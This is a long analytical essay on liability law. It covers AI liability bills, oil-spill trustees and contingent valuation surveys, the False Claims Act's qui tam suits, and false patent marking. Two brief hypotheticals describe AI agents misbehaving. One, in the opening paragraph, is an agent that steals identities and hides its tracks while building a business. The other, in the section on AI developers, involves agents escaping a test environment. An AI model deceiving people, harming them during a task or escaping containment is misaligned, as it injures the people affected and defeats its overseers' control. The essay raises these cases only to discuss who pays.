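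Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make it easier to hold an AI developer liable. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so the user could not have known. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that modified the system had intended or could have foreseen it. Courts would also presume that the agent had the state of mind they would infer from the same conduct by a person. This would help plaintiffs establish intent when software breaks into a computer. But Weil's account of the bill concerns people whom an AI system has injured and does not mention damages for a catastrophe that might have followed.

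The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. The institute argues in a summary (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. The bill would remove the need to prove it, but strict liability for the catastrophe itself does not make a bankrupt company pay. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example would still choose the basic regime.

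The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would address part of that problem. Under the bill, a company that deploys an AI product may be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Lawfare has published a proposal for frontier AI firms to share residual liability. Either would increase the money available for damages, but even $100 billion would cover only 1 percent of the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each.

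Illinois Senate Bill 3444 goes in the opposite direction. It would protect frontier developers from liability when people use their models to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) adds that a developer would qualify only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill's harm thresholds are far below the level at which victims could not be compensated. Insurers could cover a $2 billion disaster today, so the bill would excuse some developers from paying for harm when they could afford to.

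A Michigan bill on chatbots and children comes closer to penalizing risk alone. According to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, the bill would let the state's attorney general impose a civil penalty whether or not any child had been harmed. Children and their guardians could sue only if a child had suffered actual harm.

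## Oil spills and public trustees: suing for losses nobody owned

A large oil spill leaves many people who can sue. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes the simplest claims. A fishing crew loses the market price of the fish it could not catch, less the costs it saved by staying in port. A motel loses the difference between its revenue and that of a normal season. At common law the motel owner might have fared no better in court than the shopkeepers who lost their bridge, because the motel doesn't own the beach. But the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets any claimant recover profits lost through damage to natural resources.

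On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, which killed thousands of wild animals, including sea otters. The fishing crews did not own these animals, and neither did the millions of Americans who were upset by the damage but would never visit the Sound. None of them could therefore claim for the loss of the wildlife itself.

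### Officials who sue for the public

American law fills this gap with public trustees, official bodies that can sue for damage to something held for the public. The Superfund statute of 1980 (CERCLA) provides for them for releases of hazardous substances, and the Oil Pollution Act does the same for oil. Federal agencies, states and Indian tribes can all be trustees. A trustee does not have to own what the polluter damaged. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the polluter is liable to the federal government for resources "belonging to, managed by, controlled by, or appertaining to" it, which covers wild birds and open water.

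The trustees' claim is separate from the clean-up. As the EPA explains, the clean-up makes a site safe for people and the environment, while trustees recover the further cost of returning its resources to the condition they would have been in without the release. For oil, the U.S. Code adds together three sums:

- the cost of restoring the resources, replacing them or acquiring equivalent ones
- the value the public loses while it waits for restoration
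- the reasonable cost of assessing the damage.

The polluter therefore pays for assessing the damage as well as for the damage itself. Under both statutes, a court also presumes that an assessment made under the official rules is accurate unless the polluter shows otherwise. Trustees must spend what they recover on restoration, after the public has had a chance to comment on their plans. Volkswagen's mitigation trust restricted spending in a similar way.

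The Interior Department's 1986 rules under CERCLA limited trustees to the cost of restoration or the lost value of using the resource, whichever was lower. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down this limit. The court gave the example of a spill that killed a colony of fur seals at a reserve. Under the department's rules, the seals would have been valued at the market price of their pelts, about $15 each. The court also allowed trustees to claim for losses to people who value a resource without using it, provided those losses can be measured reliably.

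### From survey answers to $2.8 billion

Economists call this kind of loss passive use value, and it is hard to measure because it doesn't change what people buy or where they go. The economists Hausman, Leonard and McFadden studied recreation in Prince William Sound and put the loss from cancelled trips at only about $4 million. Alaska also wanted to claim for people who hadn't cancelled a trip, so it commissioned a contingent valuation study, a survey that asks people what they would pay for something they cannot buy in a market.

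Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, describe 18 months of preparation and 1,043 interviews in people's homes across the country. The interviewer described the damage and explained that, without action, another spill would almost certainly do similar damage within ten years. The interviewer then said that escort ships could prevent it and that a one-time tax would help pay for them. Each person voted for or against the plan at a price of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The interviewer then asked those who voted yes to vote again at a higher price, and the others at a lower one.

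The researchers used the answers to estimate how many households would pay more than a given amount. These are the figures from their later article, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003):

| Amount of tax | Households willing to pay more |
|---|---|
| $5 | 71% |
| $10 | 69% |
| $30 | 54% |
| $60 | 38% |
| $120 | 22% |
| $250 | 9% |

Support drops below half a little above $30. The 1992 report put the median at $31 and multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households, the population it had sampled:

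$31 × 90,838,000 ≈ $2.8 billion.

Sampling error alone puts the total between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion. But the correct figure to multiply is the mean, not the median. If three households would pay $0, $30 and $300, their total is $330, while three times the median is only $90. The mean, however, depends heavily on what one assumes about the few people who would pay a great deal. The 2003 article gives $4.87 billion using the lowest mean consistent with the votes, and $7.19 billion using a curve fitted to them.

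The team made other choices that lowered the figure. It counted "don't know" as a vote against the plan and showed respondents no pictures of oiled birds. It also asked what people would pay to prevent a spill, although it argued that the right question was how much money they would accept to tolerate one, since the public already had a right to an unspoiled Sound. People would probably demand more to accept a spill than they would pay to prevent one, but they tend to find being asked what they would accept implausible.

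### The same price for 2,000 birds and 200,000

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write the rules for oil spill damages, asked a panel of six experts whether such surveys were reliable enough. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired it. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had advised Alaska's team, but the panel still criticised Alaska's survey for not properly checking whether people believed its description of the Sound's recovery.

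Arrow and colleagues concluded that a good survey could be the starting point for an argument in court about damages, though it could not settle the amount. They set demanding conditions. The researchers should:

- interview a random sample, preferably face to face, with few refusals
- put the question as a vote on a tax
- describe the damage accurately and check that people have understood and believed the description
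- remind people of similar places that are undamaged, and of other things they could do with the money
- choose whichever option gives the lower figure when in doubt.

The panel wanted caution because people promise more than they pay. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether they would donate money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, and gave others the chance to donate. More people promised money than gave it, although those who gave donated about as much as the others had promised.

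The more damaging objection is that people's answers barely change with the size of the harm. In a study that the panel found striking, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that respondents were putting a price on the pleasant feeling of supporting a good cause. If they are right, the $2.8 billion estimate mainly reflects the number of US households, and a spill a tenth of the size would have produced much the same figure.

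Defenders of the method blamed that study's wording, which described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent. Both can sound like very few. The panel thought this might explain part of the result but was still worried. In their 2003 article, Carson and colleagues point out that people who doubted the escort ships would work offered less for them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who simply dislikes a new tax may also say that the plan won't work. A better test would tell randomly chosen groups about different amounts of damage.

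### Deepwater Horizon

Researchers ran that test after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. A federal judge estimated that it released 134 million gallons of oil, about twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez. The trustees commissioned a new survey, which Bishop and colleagues (2017) summarise in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*. Interviewers asked 3,656 adults to vote on a tax of between $15 and $435 to prevent another such spill. Some heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

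The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and at least $153 to prevent the longer one. The researchers multiplied $153 by 112,647,215 households to get a total of $17.2 billion. Using $136 instead would have given $15.3 billion.

The survey passed the researchers' own test, which required only that support rise with the damage. Nobody knows how much more people ought to pay to protect dolphins and corals as well, so nobody can say whether $17 is too little. Based on the published margins of error, the difference between the two averages is also only about 1.8 times its standard error, which is fairly modest evidence that the larger harm affected people's answers at all. The survey is better evidence than Alaska's against the charge that respondents ignore the size of the harm, but it doesn't show that they respond to it in the right proportion.

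BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which up to $8.8 billion was for natural resources. The $8.8 billion included $1 billion that BP had already promised for early restoration and up to $700 million for damage that might come to light later. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) reports that the trustees had the survey results before the settlement. How the parties arrived at the sum is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey affected it.

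The survey estimated what people would pay to avoid the damage, but the law starts from what it costs to repair it, so the survey's figure doesn't show that BP paid half of what it owed. The trustees drew up a restoration plan and divided the money by type of project and part of the Gulf, with the largest share going to Louisiana's coast.

Since 1996, NOAA's rules have encouraged trustees to decide how much restoration is enough by comparing the natural resources or services lost with those a project would add. Trustees can then base damages on the project's cost, without asking households what the losses are worth. Suppose oil stops 100 acres of marsh from functioning for five years, a loss of 500 acre-years. If an acre of new marsh will function for 50 years, ten acres would make up the loss before discounting. But the new marsh's benefits come later, and trustees usually discount future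 benefits by 3 percent a year. If the new marsh starts to function when the old marsh recovers, the polluter must pay for about 21 acres. At an assumed cost of $100,000 an acre, the damages are about $2.1 million.

Carson and colleagues object that this only hides the valuation, because trustees cannot know how many new acres would make the public whole without knowing how much the public values them. The objection is strongest when the replacement differs from what was lost, as when a trustee pays for marsh to make up for dead dolphins. When new marsh replaces similar marsh nearby, the acre-year calculation seems more trustworthy than the survey, because its result at least rises in proportion to the damage.

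### A trustee for a spill that has not happened

Both surveys asked whether people would pay to prevent a future spill, so the method can value harm that has not yet happened. Trustees cannot sue over such harm. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Coast Guard introduced a prevention programme much like the one in Alaska's survey. A tanker leaving Valdez later had trouble with its steering and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it clear. Alaska had recently valued the prevention of almost exactly this kind of disaster at $2.8 billion, but no trustee could have sued the tanker's owner for any of that sum.

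The Oil Pollution Act covers both spills and the "substantial threat" of a spill. But under NOAA's 1996 rule in the Federal Register, trustees claim for injury to natural resources or loss of their use. If officials close a beach because a stranded tanker might leak, the trustees may have a claim because the public has lost the use of the beach, but they have no claim if the tanker floats free before officials close anything.

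A legislature could let trustees sue for the risk of a spill. If a tanker's owner had created a 1 percent chance of a $2.8 billion loss, they could claim $28 million. But trustees can do their work after a spill because they have a visible event, a known culprit and a baseline to measure the damage against, and when there is only a risk they would often have just the culprit.

Oil spills are hard to hide, but a company may be the only one that knows about its faulty valve. A trustee for risks would therefore need inspectors or informants before it could sue. Identifying the defendant should be easier, because a risky plant or ship usually has an operator whom officials can name. After a spill, a federal fund can pay if nobody can find the polluter or the polluter cannot pay.

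The baseline is harder to establish. Even in Alaska, where scientists could compare oiled beaches with clean ones, a consultant complained in a memo of November 1990 that they used the word "oiled" inconsistently. About two-thirds of the investigators divided their sites into oiled and non-oiled without explaining how they had chosen them. To measure a risk, trustees would have to compare the probability of an accident with what it would have been if the operator had taken proper care. Shipping records make that feasible for tankers. For a technology that has never caused a disaster, trustees would face the same problem as the juries in Weil's scheme.

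There would also be nothing to restore. Trustees could spend the money on prevention, such as escort ships, but the Coast Guard required escort ships by regulation, and the cost reached consumers through oil prices. When officials know about a danger and how to prevent it, suing over the risk has little advantage over ordering the precaution.

Liability for actual spills may still have made companies more careful. Carson and colleagues noted in 2003 that the United States had had no extremely large spill since the Exxon Valdez, and suggested that fear of liability might be one reason. But the 1990 Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so the effect of damages is hard to isolate. And in 2010 the Gulf of Mexico had a spill much larger than that of the Exxon Valdez.

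### When the official would rather settle

Trustees are government bodies, and critics suspect them of settling for political reasons. Federal officials often settle fines, criminal charges and claims for damage to nature in one package, so they can trade one against another. Alaska depended on oil for most of its revenue when it negotiated with Exxon. Exxon settled in 1991 for about $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution, little more than a third of the survey's lowest estimate.

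The sum looks less suspicious given the legal risk at the time. As Carson and colleagues acknowledge, it was unclear whether an old rule of maritime law would limit Exxon's liability to the value of the ship and its cargo. Exxon had also spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration. Private plaintiffs who kept litigating did not obviously do better. In 1994 a jury awarded fishermen and others $5 billion in punitive damages, but appeals lasted until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5 million.

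The Federalist Society's *Natural Resource Damages* makes the opposite complaint, that trustees often insist on costly work at the damaged site when they could let it recover naturally or buy equivalent land elsewhere for far less. Both complaints may be right about different cases, because a trustee does not pay for an expensive restoration plan and does not personally lose anything by accepting a poor settlement.

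Courts and legislatures provide some check on settlements. In spring 1991 a federal judge rejected the criminal part of Exxon's first deal as too lenient, and Alaska's House of Representatives voted against the civil part. The parties' new deal in October raised the criminal payment somewhat but left the civil payment at $900 million.

The public has little recourse under these statutes if a trustee never brings a claim. Under the Oil Pollution Act, anyone can ask a court to make a federal official carry out a mandatory duty, but whether to sue and for how much is largely up to the official. Some other laws let private people sue on the government's behalf, but neither CERCLA nor the Oil Pollution Act lets a member of the public bring the trustee's claim for damages.

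## The False Claims Act: private suits for the government

The False Claims Act, a federal law of 1863, lets a private person bring the government's own claim for damages, which no member of the public can do over an oil spill. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government owes it three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Either the Attorney General or a private person, called a relator, can sue, and the relator receives a share of what the suit recovers. Lawyers call a relator's suit a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. The relator is often an employee who has seen the fraud from inside.

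### One suit from start to finish

Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, which ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested its COVID-19 vaccine. Judge Willett (2026) recounts in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* that Jackson repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the trial's rules and recommended that they pause enrolment. She then reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit".

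In January 2021 Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and the firm that managed the trials. A relator must file the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the defendants, and give a copy only to the government. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it. Meanwhile the Justice Department investigates and can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, which is help an ordinary plaintiff doesn't have at this stage.

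The department then decides whether to intervene. If it intervenes, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. The department declined to join Jackson's suit, the court unsealed the complaint, and she went ahead.

The district court dismissed one version of Jackson's complaint, then let her add a theory called fraud in the inducement. Under this theory, a company that obtains a contract by deception makes a false claim each time it asks for payment, even if it delivers exactly what its invoices describe. Jackson alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, that the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine if it had known, and that the government had therefore been induced by fraud to buy the doses.

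The government then asked to intervene after all, to end the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public health policy, and that the litigation would burden several agencies with demands for documents. The district court agreed to dismiss the claims. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision on 13 November 2026, nearly six years after Jackson filed. The dismissal prevents her from bringing the claims again but leaves the government free to do so.

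The appeals court followed *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court held that the government may take over and end a suit it had earlier declined to join, and that judges should refuse its request only in the most exceptional cases.

### What a successful suit pays

The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the suit, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

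| | Government joins | Government declines |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | $30 million | $30 million |
| Relator's share | 15–25% | 25–30% |
| Relator receives | $4.5–7.5 million | $7.5–9 million |
| Government keeps | $22.5–25.5 million | $21–22.5 million |

The government keeps more than twice its loss even after paying the relator, so triple damages pay for detection as well as adding to deterrence.

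The defendant also owes penalties of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. If the $10 million loss came from 1,000 invoices, the penalties would add $14 million to $28 million. The total could reach $58 million, of which a relator who had litigated alone could receive up to $17.4 million. A losing defendant must also pay the relator's reasonable legal costs. Most defendants who pay anything settle before judgment, often for about twice the loss.

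The larger share for a relator who continues alone reflects the extra work and risk. Ronald Streck, a former executive of a network of drug wholesalers, sued the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2014. He alleged that Lilly had left later price increases out of the prices it reported to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and so had paid too little in rebates. A jury found against the company. Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS turns down Eli Lilly bid to end ‘bounty hunter’ lawsuits* reports that the $183 million judgment stood after the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's appeal in May 2026. A quarter of that sum is about $46 million, but the case had taken about twelve years.

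Because the reward grows with the loss, an employee who notices a fraud early has a financial reason to let it continue. Congress limited this problem with a rule that only the first relator to file can pursue a given fraud while the suit is pending, so an employee who waits risks losing the whole reward to a colleague.

### From English informers to the 1986 amendments

From the Middle Ages, the English Parliament passed statutes that let a "common informer" sue over an offence and keep part of the penalty. The Crown had few officials to enforce its laws, and informers cost it little. Some informers made a living from these suits, and some threatened to sue over technical breaches unless they were paid. Parliament began restricting informers in the sixteenth century, but a few of the old statutes remained in use into the twentieth. In 1931 an informer sued a London cinema company for opening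 on Sundays, in breach of an Act of 1780. Parliament abolished these suits in the Common Informers Act 1951.

The United States continued to allow private suits on the government's behalf. Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War, after contractors had cheated the Union Army, and offered the private plaintiffs, called relators, half of what they recovered. The reward attracted people who had not uncovered any fraud themselves. In *Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the Supreme Court let a relator proceed although the defendants said he had copied his allegations from a criminal indictment. Congress responded that year by cutting the rewards and barring suits based on information the government already had.

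The bar kept out useful informants as well as copyists. In 1984 an appeals court dismissed a suit by the state of Wisconsin because the federal government already knew about the fraud, even though Wisconsin had reported it. Relators had little reason to come forward under those rules. In 1986 Congress replaced the bar with a narrower one, raised damages from double to triple, guaranteed most successful relators a minimum share and protected employees from retaliation.

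Under the present version, a court must dismiss a suit based on allegations that certain public sources have already disclosed, unless the relator is an "original source" of the information or the government opposes dismissal. This is a sensible compromise, since a reward for finding fraud is wasted on someone who read about it in a government report.

### What the suits have recovered

Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987 and a record 1,297 in the year to 30 September 2025. The table gives the latest figures from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*.

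| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | 980 | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Recovered in qui tam suits the government pursued | $2.32 billion | $3.05 billion | $53.11 billion |
| Recovered in qui tam suits it declined | $0.31 billion | $2.29 billion | $7.86 billion |
| Recovered in cases without a relator | $0.50 billion | $1.55 billion | $24.68 billion |
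| Total recovered | $3.13 billion | $6.89 billion | $85.65 billion |
| Paid to relators | $0.48 billion | $0.33 billion | $9.96 billion |

Suits by relators account for 71 percent of the money recovered since 1986, and 78 percent in 2025. Most of the money comes from health care, where the government pays too many bills to check each one.

The record total for 2025 counts court judgments as "recovered" even if nobody has paid them yet. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* lists among them a $1.6 billion trial verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, which has appealed. The department records relators' awards only on money collected, which is why relators received 6 percent of the 2025 qui tam total, well below the statutory minimum.

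The Janssen case also distorts the comparison between suits the government joined and suits it declined. Declined suits produced 43 percent of the qui tam total in 2025, up from 12 percent the year before. Without the Janssen verdict, they would have produced about $0.7 billion instead of $2.3 billion.

Over the whole period, declined suits brought in only 13 percent of qui tam recoveries, although the government declines most of the suits that relators file. We can't tell from this how much difference government lawyers make, because the department prefers strong cases with a lot of money at stake, and those would probably have recovered more anyway. A declined suit can still succeed, as relators showed in the Lilly case.

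Mendoza, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, calculates that qui tam recoveries that year equalled only about 0.076 percent of the government's spending. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that fraud costs between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. On that estimate, even 2025's record recoveries equal only 1 to 2 percent of annual losses. The suits uncover a still smaller share of fraud, because defendants usually pay a multiple of what they took. If a fraudster's chance of paying is close to this low, triple damages are far below what the formula requires to make up for the fraudsters who escape.

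### Suing over somebody else's loss

A relator may have lost nothing and so lack the concrete injury that federal courts require. The Supreme Court explained why relators can nevertheless sue in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for the agency, alleged that it had overcharged the EPA by exaggerating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects.

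Justice Scalia's majority opinion treated the False Claims Act as assigning part of the government's claim to the relator. People can ordinarily transfer legal claims. If a shopkeeper sells an unpaid bill to a debt collector, the collector can sue the customer although the shopkeeper suffered the loss. The Court held that the prospect of being paid if he won was not enough by itself to let Stevens sue, because someone who bets on the outcome of a lawsuit has the same kind of stake and a bet doesn't entitle anyone to bring the suit.

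The Court also relied heavily on history. English informers had sued for centuries, and the first American Congresses had passed similar laws, so the people who wrote the Constitution evidently thought courts could properly hear these suits. Stevens still lost, because the Court held that the Act doesn't allow a private person to sue a state agency.

The assignment theory requires a claim to assign. In *Stevens* the government had suffered both a breach of its laws and a loss of money, so the Court did not have to decide whether the breach alone, a sovereign injury, would have been enough. In the usual case the fraud has a victim, the Treasury, which is entitled to sue and has thousands of lawyers, but doesn't sue because it doesn't know about the fraud. A false diagnosis code looks like any other code to the Medicare official who receives it, much as Services Australia saw nothing wrong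 with its portal until OpenAI's email arrived.

The Act therefore helps when the government has a claim but doesn't know about it, not when no claim exists. It could not have solved the problem of the dead seabirds, because nobody had a claim over the birds to share with a relator until Congress created public trustees. Congress could now try assigning part of the trustees' claim to private citizens, which might help when a trustee fails to notice the damage or prefers not to sue. This would not help with the chemical plant with the faulty valve, because the government has no claim for damages to assign in that case.

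Relators sometimes sue over conduct the government already knows about. Lilly reportedly gave the government clear notice of its pricing method and stopped using it shortly afterwards, in 2017. In its petition to the Supreme Court, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Eli Lilly asks SCOTUS to end ‘bounty hunter’ federal fraud suits*, Lilly complained that officials never tell companies they are wrong and that an "unaccountable relator" then surprises them. The worry is reasonable when the rules are unclear, because a relator profits from the strictest plausible reading of them. But the relator must still convince a court that the defendant acted knowingly, and the jury found that Lilly had.

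### Whether Congress may hand out the government's power

*Stevens* expressly left open whether the False Claims Act violates Article II. Opponents of qui tam suits argue that it violates three clauses: the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to the President; the Take Care Clause, which requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed; and the Appointments Clause, which sets out how officers of the United States are appointed.

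Justice Thomas, the only dissenter in *Polansky*, revived these arguments and wrote that the relator provisions are in a constitutional "twilight zone". He suggested that representing the United States in court is an executive power, which Congress cannot give to a private person. He doubted that treating the government's claim as assigned to the relator solves this problem, even if it gives the relator standing. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed with the majority's decision but wanted the Court to consider the constitutional question in a future case.

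A Florida case soon tested the argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, had sued her employer and several related companies in 2019 for allegedly submitting false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The government declined to join. Almost five years later the defendants argued that Zafirov had no constitutional authority to sue.

Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a continuing position established by law. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Fla. Med. Assocs., LLC* (M.D. Fla. 2024), Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle found that Zafirov, the relator, met both conditions. Zafirov had chosen the defendants, the legal theories and the evidence, and her choices could bind the federal government on appeal. Mizelle reasoned that the "office of relator" exists even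 when nobody fills it. Because nobody had appointed Zafirov to that office, Mizelle dismissed the case, and she did not rule on the other two clauses.

On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, unanimously reversed her decision. Judge Branch (2026) held in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that a relator has no continuing position and so is not an officer. She compared relators with two nineteenth-century figures whom the Supreme Court had not considered officers: a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee and a merchant called on to value particular imports. Like them, a relator works case by case and draws no salary.

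The defendants' best precedent was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which treated an independent counsel as an officer even though the job was temporary and limited to one task. Branch answered that an independent counsel was on the public payroll and that a successor would take over the same investigation. By contrast, if a relator gives up, no other relator can take over her case, and if she dies, her estate continues it. This answer is convincing on the Appointments Clause. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the district court.

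Some of its reasoning may help opponents there. Zafirov won because she is a temporary outsider with no government job, and opponents can argue that such a person should not exercise federal power at all. Her side can answer that she is pursuing a claim the government has partly assigned to her, and that the early Congresses saw nothing wrong with similar suits. Opponents reply that an old practice can still be unconstitutional.

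The Take Care argument looks weaker, because it depends on the President having little control over relators. The government can investigate before the defendant hears of the suit, and it can take over the case or seek to end it years later. Jackson's defeat helps other relators by showing how far that control extends. The control is still incomplete, because the government must show good cause for intervening and get a judge's approval to end a suit it has declined to join, whereas the President could order a government lawyer to drop a case.

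Other courts may reach the remaining questions first. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary has raised the constitutional issue in its Third Circuit appeal of the $1.6 billion verdict. Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock*, written before the Eleventh Circuit ruled, reports that the Third Circuit heard argument in 2026 and then referred the parties to mediation, so it may never decide the point. The Fifth Circuit upheld the provisions in 2001, but two of its judges have since suggested reconsidering them. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, a challenge was still pending there after the September ruling.

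Lilly asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Act, but the Court rejected its petition without comment or dissent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* considers review less likely now, because the appeals courts agree with one another and part of Zafirov's case is unresolved.

A decision against relators would probably still let the government use their information and sue in its own name. Holland & Knight note that the Florida ruling concerned only suits that the government had declined to join, which have produced a small part of the money recovered. But the loss could be larger than that. If relators could not continue alone, a case would end whenever the Justice Department declined to join it, and some people with good evidence might decide a suit was no longer worth the risk to their careers.

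### Where the Act could reach an AI developer

An AI developer that sells to the federal government could face a qui tam suit if it lied to win a contract or to keep being paid under one. The relator would have to prove that the developer knowingly made a false statement connected with a claim for payment, and that the statement was material, meaning broadly that it could have influenced the decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so deliberately avoiding its own test results would not protect the developer.

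False assurances about security are an obvious target for these suits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports further cases against contractors that knowingly broke the cybersecurity rules in their contracts. Suppose a developer's sales team knew of repeated alerts about agents escaping from a test environment, but assured a federal agency that no agent had ever escaped. The case would depend on what people at the company knew when they gave that assurance. The relator would not have to prove that the agents' intentions counted as the company's, which is the main difficulty under the hacking statutes.

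A product can also lead to a claim even if it works as intended. Jarvis (2026), in *Philips Can't Escape FCA Suit Over Chinese-Made CPAPs*, reports that a federal judge has let a whistleblower proceed with most of a suit over the origin of breathing machines sold to the Department of Veterans Affairs. A developer might similarly be liable for misdescribing where it stores an agency's data, or which safety tests a model had passed, if the agency had made those things a condition of payment.

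Damages depend on what the government lost. In 2025 the Defense Department capped each of its agreements with four AI developers at $200 million. If a developer had obtained the full sum by fraud and its work was worthless, triple damages would be $600 million, and a relator whose suit the government joined would receive between $90 million and $150 million. That should be enough to interest an employee with evidence. But OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1 in 2025. Triple damages on such a contract would be $3, plus the penalties, even if the developer had lied about a danger to millions of people.

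A developer with no federal money at stake is largely outside the Act, however dangerous its models are. Lying to a safety regulator creates liability under the Act only if the lie helps the company obtain government money or avoid paying the government money it already owes.

Employees who raise concerns may also have less protection under the Act than they expect. Jackson brought a separate retaliation claim, which the courts dismissed because she had not adequately alleged that she had engaged in activity the Act protects or that Ventavia knew she had. The Act's protection against retaliation covers efforts to stop fraud on the government. If a researcher warns managers that a model is dangerous but doesn't mention any false statement to a federal customer, a retaliation claim could fail for the same reason.

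Even a relator with strong evidence would depend on the government's cooperation. An agency might want the suit to end because it relies on the developer's models or wants to avoid handing over documents about how it uses them. Under *Polansky*, the Justice Department could usually get the suit dismissed.

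## False patent marking and Texas's abortion law: rewards for people who were not harmed

A relator under the False Claims Act usually sues over money the government has lost. Two other American laws have rewarded people for suing when neither they nor the government had lost anything. A federal patent law let anybody sue a company for marking its goods with a false patent number. Texas Senate Bill 8, in effect since September 2021, lets almost anybody sue a person who performs or assists an abortion after about the sixth week of pregnancy. The patent law led to hundreds of suits, many over marks that had done little harm. Hardly anyone sued under the Texas law, but the number of abortions at Texas clinics fell by about half in the month it took effect.

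### A fine for each article

Manufacturers print patent numbers on their products to warn competitors not to copy them. A false number can deter a competitor who was free to copy the product, or make it pay a lawyer to check the patent. Section 292 of the US patent code therefore set a fine of up to $500 for each offence of marking an unpatented article to deceive the public. Anybody could sue for the fine and keep half, and the government took the rest. According to Jones Day's *Pequignot v. Solo Cup*, people rarely used the provision or its predecessors in the century before 2008, and most who did were competitors already in a patent dispute.

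Courts had kept the reward small by reading the word "offence" narrowly. In 1910 a federal appeals court in Boston, applying an earlier version of the law with a minimum penalty of $100, treated a continuous run of marking as one offence. It thought Congress could hardly have meant penalties to "accumulate as fast as a printing press or stamping machine might operate". Congress replaced the $100 minimum with a $500 maximum in 1952. Many judges still imposed a single fine for years of false marking, while others imposed one for each day or week.

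The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, ended both methods in *Forest Group, Inc. v. Bon Tool Co* (2009). Forest sold stilts for construction workers and marked them with the number of a patent on stilts with a lined clamp. It sued a competitor, Bon Tool, for infringement, and Bon Tool counterclaimed for false marking. By November 2007 Forest knew from a court ruling that its stilts lacked the lining, but it ordered more of them marked with the number. The trial judge treated that decision as a single offence and fined Forest $500. The Federal Circuit held that each falsely marked article was a separate offence.

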